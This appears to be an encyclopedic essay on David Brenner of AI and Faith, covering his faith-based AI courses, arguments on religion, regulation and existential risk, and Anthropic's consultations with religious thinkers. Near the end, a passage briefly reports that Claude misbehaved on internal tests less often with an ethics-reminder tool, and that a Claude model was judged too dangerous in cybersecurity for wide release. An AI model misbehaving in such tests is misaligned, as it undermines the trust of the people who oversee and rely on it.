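The partners planned to try the courses in non-denominational churches in Southern California and in mosques around San Francisco and Seattle. AI and Faith and IST's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI* (2026) thanks eight local partners but names only seven. Three are Muslim: Lighthouse Mosque in Oakland, Zaytuna College in Berkeley and the Iman Center near Seattle, an early partner of AI and Faith. The other four are Christian, three in Pasadena and one in San Jose, outside Southern California.

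Each course has five units. The recommended time for each unit is one to two hours for Christian groups and at least an hour and a half for Muslim groups, based partly on feedback from the pilots. Participants study how AI works along with the relevant teaching of their own religion, and in the last unit they decide how to respond to AI. The organisers expect members of the same group to reach different decisions. That fits Brenner's principle that nobody should have to water down their beliefs, but it also means a congregation could finish the course better informed and no closer to acting together. The finished courses came out only in November 2026, too recently to tell how many congregations will use them.

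Brenner seems to have had little to do with the content. Mark Graves spoke for AI and Faith at the launch. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI Partners* credits Graves; Ali-Reza Bhojani, who teaches Islamic ethics at the University of Birmingham; and Kutter Callaway, a theologian at Fuller Theological Seminary. Brenner is also not among the fifteen people listed in the institute's *Meet the Religious Voices and Responsible AI Steering Committee* (2026). As chair, he reported the grant to members and presumably had a say in accepting it.

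## Brenner's public arguments about AI

Brenner has made his case mostly in interviews, usually with Christian hosts. The main exceptions are two newspaper pieces. In autumn 2019 Melissa Hellmann of the Seattle Times met him at Queen Anne Lutheran Church, where about 30 people had come for a talk on transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits with technology. The Columbian reprinted her story that November. Kinstler's essay appeared in the New York Times in July 2021.

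Brenner became a frequent podcast guest in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a popular subject. The Museum of the Bible's *AI and the Bible with David Brenner* (2023) came out on June 12 and the Beatrice Institute's *AI and Faith with David Brenner* (2023) on August 23. On September 19 he was the fourth guest in a series about AI on Fuller Theological Seminary's *Conversing with Mark Labberton*. The series drew partly on AI and Faith's work. He also talked to a pastor on Saddleback Church's *Doable Discipleship*, probably in the same year. His writing from 2025 and 2026 is on AI and Faith's site and is mostly reports and fundraising appeals, though he develops an argument of his own in his April 2025 essay on the law.

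### The case for religious voices

Brenner's central argument is that believers belong in the debate about AI because AI raises questions about human nature, free will, truth and the purpose of work, and religions have worked on those questions for thousands of years.

He was already making the first claim in 2019, when he told Hellmann that AI presents "fundamental life questions that have now become business [ones]". One of his examples was whether robots should ever have rights, or whether that would be like giving rights to a refrigerator. In 2023, he said in the Museum of the Bible's *AI and the Bible* that nobody calls a smart refrigerator a liar when it is wrong about how much cottage cheese is left, and he thought it just as mistaken to say that a chatbot lies. In his view, Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who in 2022 took a chatbot to be sentient, had confused functioning like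 a person with being conscious.

The example supports Brenner's first claim better than he may have intended, because he treated as settled a question that others consider open. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, reported that the AI company Anthropic now says its chatbot, Claude, might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status". Anyone who takes that possibility seriously has to ask what a mind is and what people owe to one, and theologians and philosophers have long studied both questions. But much of the debate on AI is less profound. For example, whether facial recognition is accurate enough for police use depends mainly on error rates and the law, on which theologians have no special expertise.

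Brenner's second claim is a reply to Harari's charge that neither scripture nor most clergy can help with AI. He argues that scripture can help because it deals with people, who keep making the same mistakes. He gave Kinstler two examples from Genesis: "The Fall: Can you know too much? Babel: Can you try too hard?" Adam and Eve eat from the tree of knowledge and lose Eden, and the builders of Babel try to build a tower to heaven until God confuses their language. In the Beatrice Institute interview, he predicted, based on the Fall, that if a tool can be put to bad uses as well as good ones, people will do both, however well it is designed.

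That prediction is sensible, but it doesn't depend on Genesis. Brenner seldom shows how a biblical story would help someone choose between two product designs. He relies more on the idea that religion gives ethics a firmer foundation. He wanted to ask the industry's ethicists "who do you say we are, and why do you say that?", and he expected them to answer that everyone deserves fairness and respect "for unarticulated reasons". That expectation is unfair to secular philosophy. Kant, for example, thought people deserved respect because they can reason and set their own goals. A Christian may find that less secure than the belief that God made people in his image, but an atheist will find it more secure.

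### Conflict, disagreement and distraction

Brenner himself raised the objection that long experience with a question doesn't guarantee good answers, and that religions have often behaved badly while holding theirs. He told Huizinga that many people would call sectarian religion "the last thing we want at the table", and he attributed this to its record. He said believers should enter the debate "from a position of equal corruption". They had some wisdom to offer, he said, "but we don't necessarily bring better behavior".

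He did think that individuals could change through the Holy Spirit, and that social reform could follow. His example was the Second Great Awakening, a wave of Protestant revivals in nineteenth-century America, which he credited with helping to start the campaigns against slavery and for women's rights. A counterexample from the same history is the Southern Baptist Convention, which Brenner named in that interview as a potential ally on AI. It began in 1845, when Baptists in the South broke away to defend slaveholding. Given his admission, Brenner can't ask people to trust religious institutions as moral authorities, though he can still ask them to consider religious ideas.

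Religions also disagree with one another. After a meeting between AI companies and religious leaders, Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis said that "religious communities see priorities differently" (Associated Press, *Tech is turning increasingly to religion*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In 2023, Brenner's answer to such differences was to leave doctrine aside and work on what the religions share, such as the duty to love one's neighbour.

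Agreement between religions can produce specific demands. Axios (2026) reported that 20 religious leaders wrote to Congress in April 2026 asking it to limit AI weapons, arguing that nobody should leave a decision to kill to a machine. They also objected that the Pentagon's existing rule on human judgment was vague and that the defense secretary could change it without Congress. Agreement may be harder to reach within a religion, on matters closer to worship. Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026) describes rabbis and scholars debating whether AI should write sermons or serve as a study partner. When the Orthodox Union released an app that uses AI to help people study Torah, some of the criticism came from within the organization.

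Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and was the US science envoy for AI under President Biden, doubts that religion is the best place to look for help. She told the Associated Press that Silicon Valley had naively hoped to find universal principles of ethics. She suggested that companies, having failed to find them, may now be turning to religion to deal with "ethically gray situations". She said that at best this was a distraction, and at worst it drew attention away from "things that really matter".

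Chowdhury was criticising the companies and didn't mention Brenner, who isn't known to have replied publicly. He would probably accept some of what she said. He told Huizinga that "we can't trust the creators", given the commercial and political forces behind them, and AI and Faith has never promised a universal ethics. The charge of distraction is harder to answer. A company that spends a day with theologians discussing its chatbot's character may look thoughtful without changing how it sells the chatbot or to whom. The letter on weapons is the better reply, because the religious leaders chose its subject and addressed it to people who could make a law.

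Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, went further in the same story, saying people should question whether to build these systems at all. Brenner comes close to this when he says "we don't have to take what's on offer", but he was advising people who use AI, and he mostly assumes that companies will keep building it. *Religious Actors as Friction Creators Shaping the AI Dialogue* (2025), a law article from Emory University, gives believers the role of creating friction in a fast-moving debate, which suits both Baker and Brenner.

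### Externalities and regulation

Brenner's view of business draws more on economics than on theology. "Capitalism just isn't interested in capturing all its externalities," he told Kinstler, and he compared AI with oil and climate change. An externality is a cost that a business activity imposes on people outside it. Suppose a company rents out a voice-cloning tool for $10 a month, and a scammer uses it to imitate a woman's grandson and take $8,000 from her. The company earns $10 and bears none of her loss. Unless a law makes the company check its customers or share such losses, it has little financial reason to do either.

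In 2023 Brenner applied this view to a new essay by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen on why AI would save the world. "I think there are better saviors of the world," Brenner said. He expected much good from AI, provided that governments regulated it more than Andreessen wanted. Andreessen had argued that campaigns for regulation bring together "Baptists", who sincerely believe in it, and "bootleggers", who stand to profit from it, and that the bootleggers tend to win. Brenner didn't address this argument, although it is a serious worry for a religious organisation. Large AI companies can afford lawyers to help them comply with complicated rules, but their smaller competitors may not be able to. In November 2025, RealClearBooks' *AI Regulation is Not Enough. We Need AI Morals* named Andreessen among the technology leaders who had mocked appeals like Pope Leo's for AI developers to cultivate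 "moral discernment".

Brenner's 2025 essay for AI and Faith shows the kind of problem he wants the law to deal with, though he hasn't named a law he would pass. American judges increasingly consult software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its makers usually refuse to reveal how it works because they regard the model as their intellectual property. A judge may find the software's score easier to defend than a personal judgment, without fully understanding the reasons for the ruling. Brenner also asked who would answer for "malpractice" when a chatbot gives legal advice. He was happy to see lawyers lose their monopoly, but he wanted somebody to remain accountable.

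In his end-of-year report for AI and Faith, Brenner supported religious apps meeting standards that an outside body could measure and certify. A nonprofit can pursue this kind of regulation without lobbying, but the least careful developers can decline to take part.

### Who writes a model's constitution

Brenner had only just read about Anthropic when he discussed it with Huizinga in 2023. During training, the company has Claude criticise and revise its own answers according to a written set of principles, which Anthropic calls a constitution. Brenner agreed that chatbots needed some moral framework, but asked "who made the constitution?" and said it "shouldn't just be what bubbles up from big tech".

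Hills (2026), in *Anthropic Revamps Claude’s AI Constitution to Address Potential Consciousness*, reports that Anthropic was drawing rules at the time from sources that included the UN's human rights declaration and Apple's terms of service. This doesn't quite answer Brenner, since somebody at Anthropic still had to choose the rules.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a much longer description of the character it wants Claude to have. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five Anthropic staff and "several Claude models" among its contributors. Willison (2026) noticed that two of the document's fifteen external reviewers were Catholic clergy: Bishop Paul Tighe, who has a background in moral theology, and Brendan McGuire, a pastor in Los Altos. McGuire has a master's degree in computer science and mathematics, which makes him a small counterexample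 to Harari's remark about priests and science.

Anthropic then invited about 15 religious thinkers, including AI and Faith's executive director, Greg Cootsona, to meetings in late March. In Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, Cootsona recalled the staff saying, "These questions have become too big for us." The first participants were Christian, and Anthropic later included people of other religions. By May it had talked to people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, according to Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026). The company said it didn't want to align Claude with any one tradition and wanted to learn what these groups knew about how good character forms.

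At least one experiment came out of the talks. In a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, participants discussed how a mentor can act as an outside conscience. Anthropic's researchers then gave Claude a tool it could use mid-task to call up a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude misbehaved markedly less often on several internal tests. The researchers didn't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing to reflect. It is also unclear how much the idea owes to religion, since a psychologist might have suggested it.

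Companies now put Brenner's question to the kind of people he had in mind, although nothing suggests that he prompted Anthropic to do this. Anthropic still chooses whom to consult and what to use. Brian Green of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, who attended the March meetings, found the staff sincere but remembered some uncertainty about "what do we do with this information". Other participants wondered at first whether the company wanted political allies, according to the center's *Can AI be a ‘Child of God’?*. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, told Scientific American that it may make more sense to judge companies by their actions than to guess at their sincerity.

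Consultation hasn't produced a simple account of where Claude's values come from, either. Quartz reports that when two dozen conservative thinkers at a lunch asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether Claude's ethics were Christian, Aristotelian or Nietzschean, he said he wasn't sure. In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues suggest a secular solution. They would tie the constitution's undefined ethical terms to human rights law, which at least has public authors. In a New York Times essay excerpted by Currier (2026), the psychologist David DeSteno argued that religion can't help Claude much because it improves people partly through their bodies, and Claude doesn't have one.

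### Catastrophic risk

Brenner dismissed the danger of hostile machines when he first came across the idea around 2017. By 2023 he was urging caution, largely because people who worked in technology had become worried. He told Huizinga that when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left a well-paid job at Google to speak about the risks, it "has to get your attention". He also told the Museum of the Bible about a survey in which technology professionals put the chance of existential harm to humanity at about 10%, and asked who would board an aeroplane with those odds.

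The aeroplane comparison closely resembles the opening of a March 2023 New York Times essay that Harari co-wrote. There, half of the researchers surveyed put the risk at 10% or more. Brenner left out the "half", so his listeners may have thought the experts agreed more than they did.

Brenner has offered no argument of his own about how AI might cause a catastrophe. "Whether or not it's a real threat," he said, many serious developers believe it is, and people should therefore pause and use AI wisely. This reasoning is in tension with his view that the developers can't be trusted. A lawyer could reconcile the two by applying a rule about hearsay. American courts sometimes admit it if the statement was against the speaker's own interest, because people seldom say such things unless they believe them. Hinton's warning fits the rule fairly well, since he gave up a job to make it. A warning from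 someone who is still selling AI fits less well, because the warning also advertises how powerful the product is.

Brenner contrasted these fears with the opinion of Don Howard, a Notre Dame philosopher who works on military ethics. AI and Faith had asked Howard to compare Hinton with Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. By Brenner's account, Howard thought the risks weren't comparable, because nuclear weapons physically exist and could destroy everything, whereas robot overlords remain speculative. Brenner added that AI creates risks of surveillance and control that people have never faced.

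His later writing is closer to that second worry. In the 2025 essay he wrote that AI was developing "agentic capability of its own", and that people were "increasingly ceding control" to it because the results were so attractive. This can happen without any conflict between people and machines, as when a judge stops questioning a risk score. The more dramatic fears have gained some support too. According to DeSteno's essay, Anthropic said in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview posed too great a cybersecurity threat for wide release.

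### Stewardship and the idol

Brenner argues that people should be stewards of AI, looking after it and using it well on behalf of someone else, who for a Christian is God. He took the idea from Jesus's parable of the talents, in which a master leaves money with his servants and throws out the one who buried his share for safety. Brenner concluded that refusing to use AI could also be a failure.

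Brenner takes his warning against the opposite failure from Isaiah 44, in which a man burns half a log to warm himself and cook his food, then carves the other half into an idol and prays to it. In the Beatrice Institute interview, Brenner said he expected people to treat AI the same way, using it for everything they could and before long worshipping it, falling in love with it and letting it run their lives.

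The comparison is vivid, but it leaves out the difficulty of knowing how much to trust a chatbot. Isaiah's man is ridiculous because the wood can't answer him, whereas a chatbot does answer, often correctly, so some trust in it is reasonable. Brenner partly acknowledged this when he said that the only new thing about AI was how extraordinarily well it functions.

Brenner told the Museum of the Bible that devices connecting brains to computers were already helping deaf people hear and might soon help blind people see, "just like Jesus at Capernaum". He contrasted this with privileged parents using technology to improve their children, which reminded him of eugenics. Most people would probably agree with him in clear cases that healing is good and the pursuit of perfection is suspect, but the principle is harder to apply to, say, an implant that restores a deaf man's hearing and also lets him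 hear better than his neighbours.

Brenner called himself an optimist "by faith" because he believes the world has a good end whatever happens before it. On AI alone, he placed himself "in between" optimism and pessimism, and his arguments do not depend on AI turning out well.

### Chatbots as clergy, and machine creativity

In 2023 Huizinga asked Brenner whether chatbots could do the work of a pastor and whether somebody should "send a bot to seminary". Brenner thought chatbots could be useful for people with first questions about religion, who might feel safer with something they could switch off. He described the seminary as a carefully chosen set of religious texts that would keep the chatbot accurate. He preferred separate chatbots for separate traditions, and feared one that "just makes up a new religion".

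Many people have since taken up the practice. OpenAI reports more than 70 million requests about religion a week, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Sacred and/or Synthetic?* (2026), a notice for a Harvard event. The notice also mentions apps for talking with a simulated Jesus and new AI-based religions. Christianity Daily's *California Pastor Creates 24/7 Digital AI Version of Himself* describes a pastor in Vallejo whose congregation can ask his AI double for advice at any hour. Brenner's guess about first questions has some support from Ben Pilgreen, a San Francisco pastor, who said in Religion Watch's *Outspoken faith finds a niche in Silicon Valley* (2026), "Most of our new congregants found us through ChatGPT." DZ Kalman, who studies Judaism and technology, told Jewish Insider that religious people would like at least one place free of machines.

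Brenner was less sure about creativity. In the same 2023 interview he said that AI could already write good titles and advertising, and that office workers now had more to fear from it than he had expected. He called AI art derivative but conceded that most human art is too. He thought it lacked craft, a person's long struggle with an idea and a material. He said nobody would want to listen to a symphony you could get by pushing a button.

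Listeners have turned out to be less particular, at least about songs. AI and Faith has since recruited Maya Ackerman, a computer scientist whose programs help people write lyrics and melodies and, according to the organization, have contributed to number-one hits. Songwriters still worked on those hits, so Brenner could say that some craft remained.
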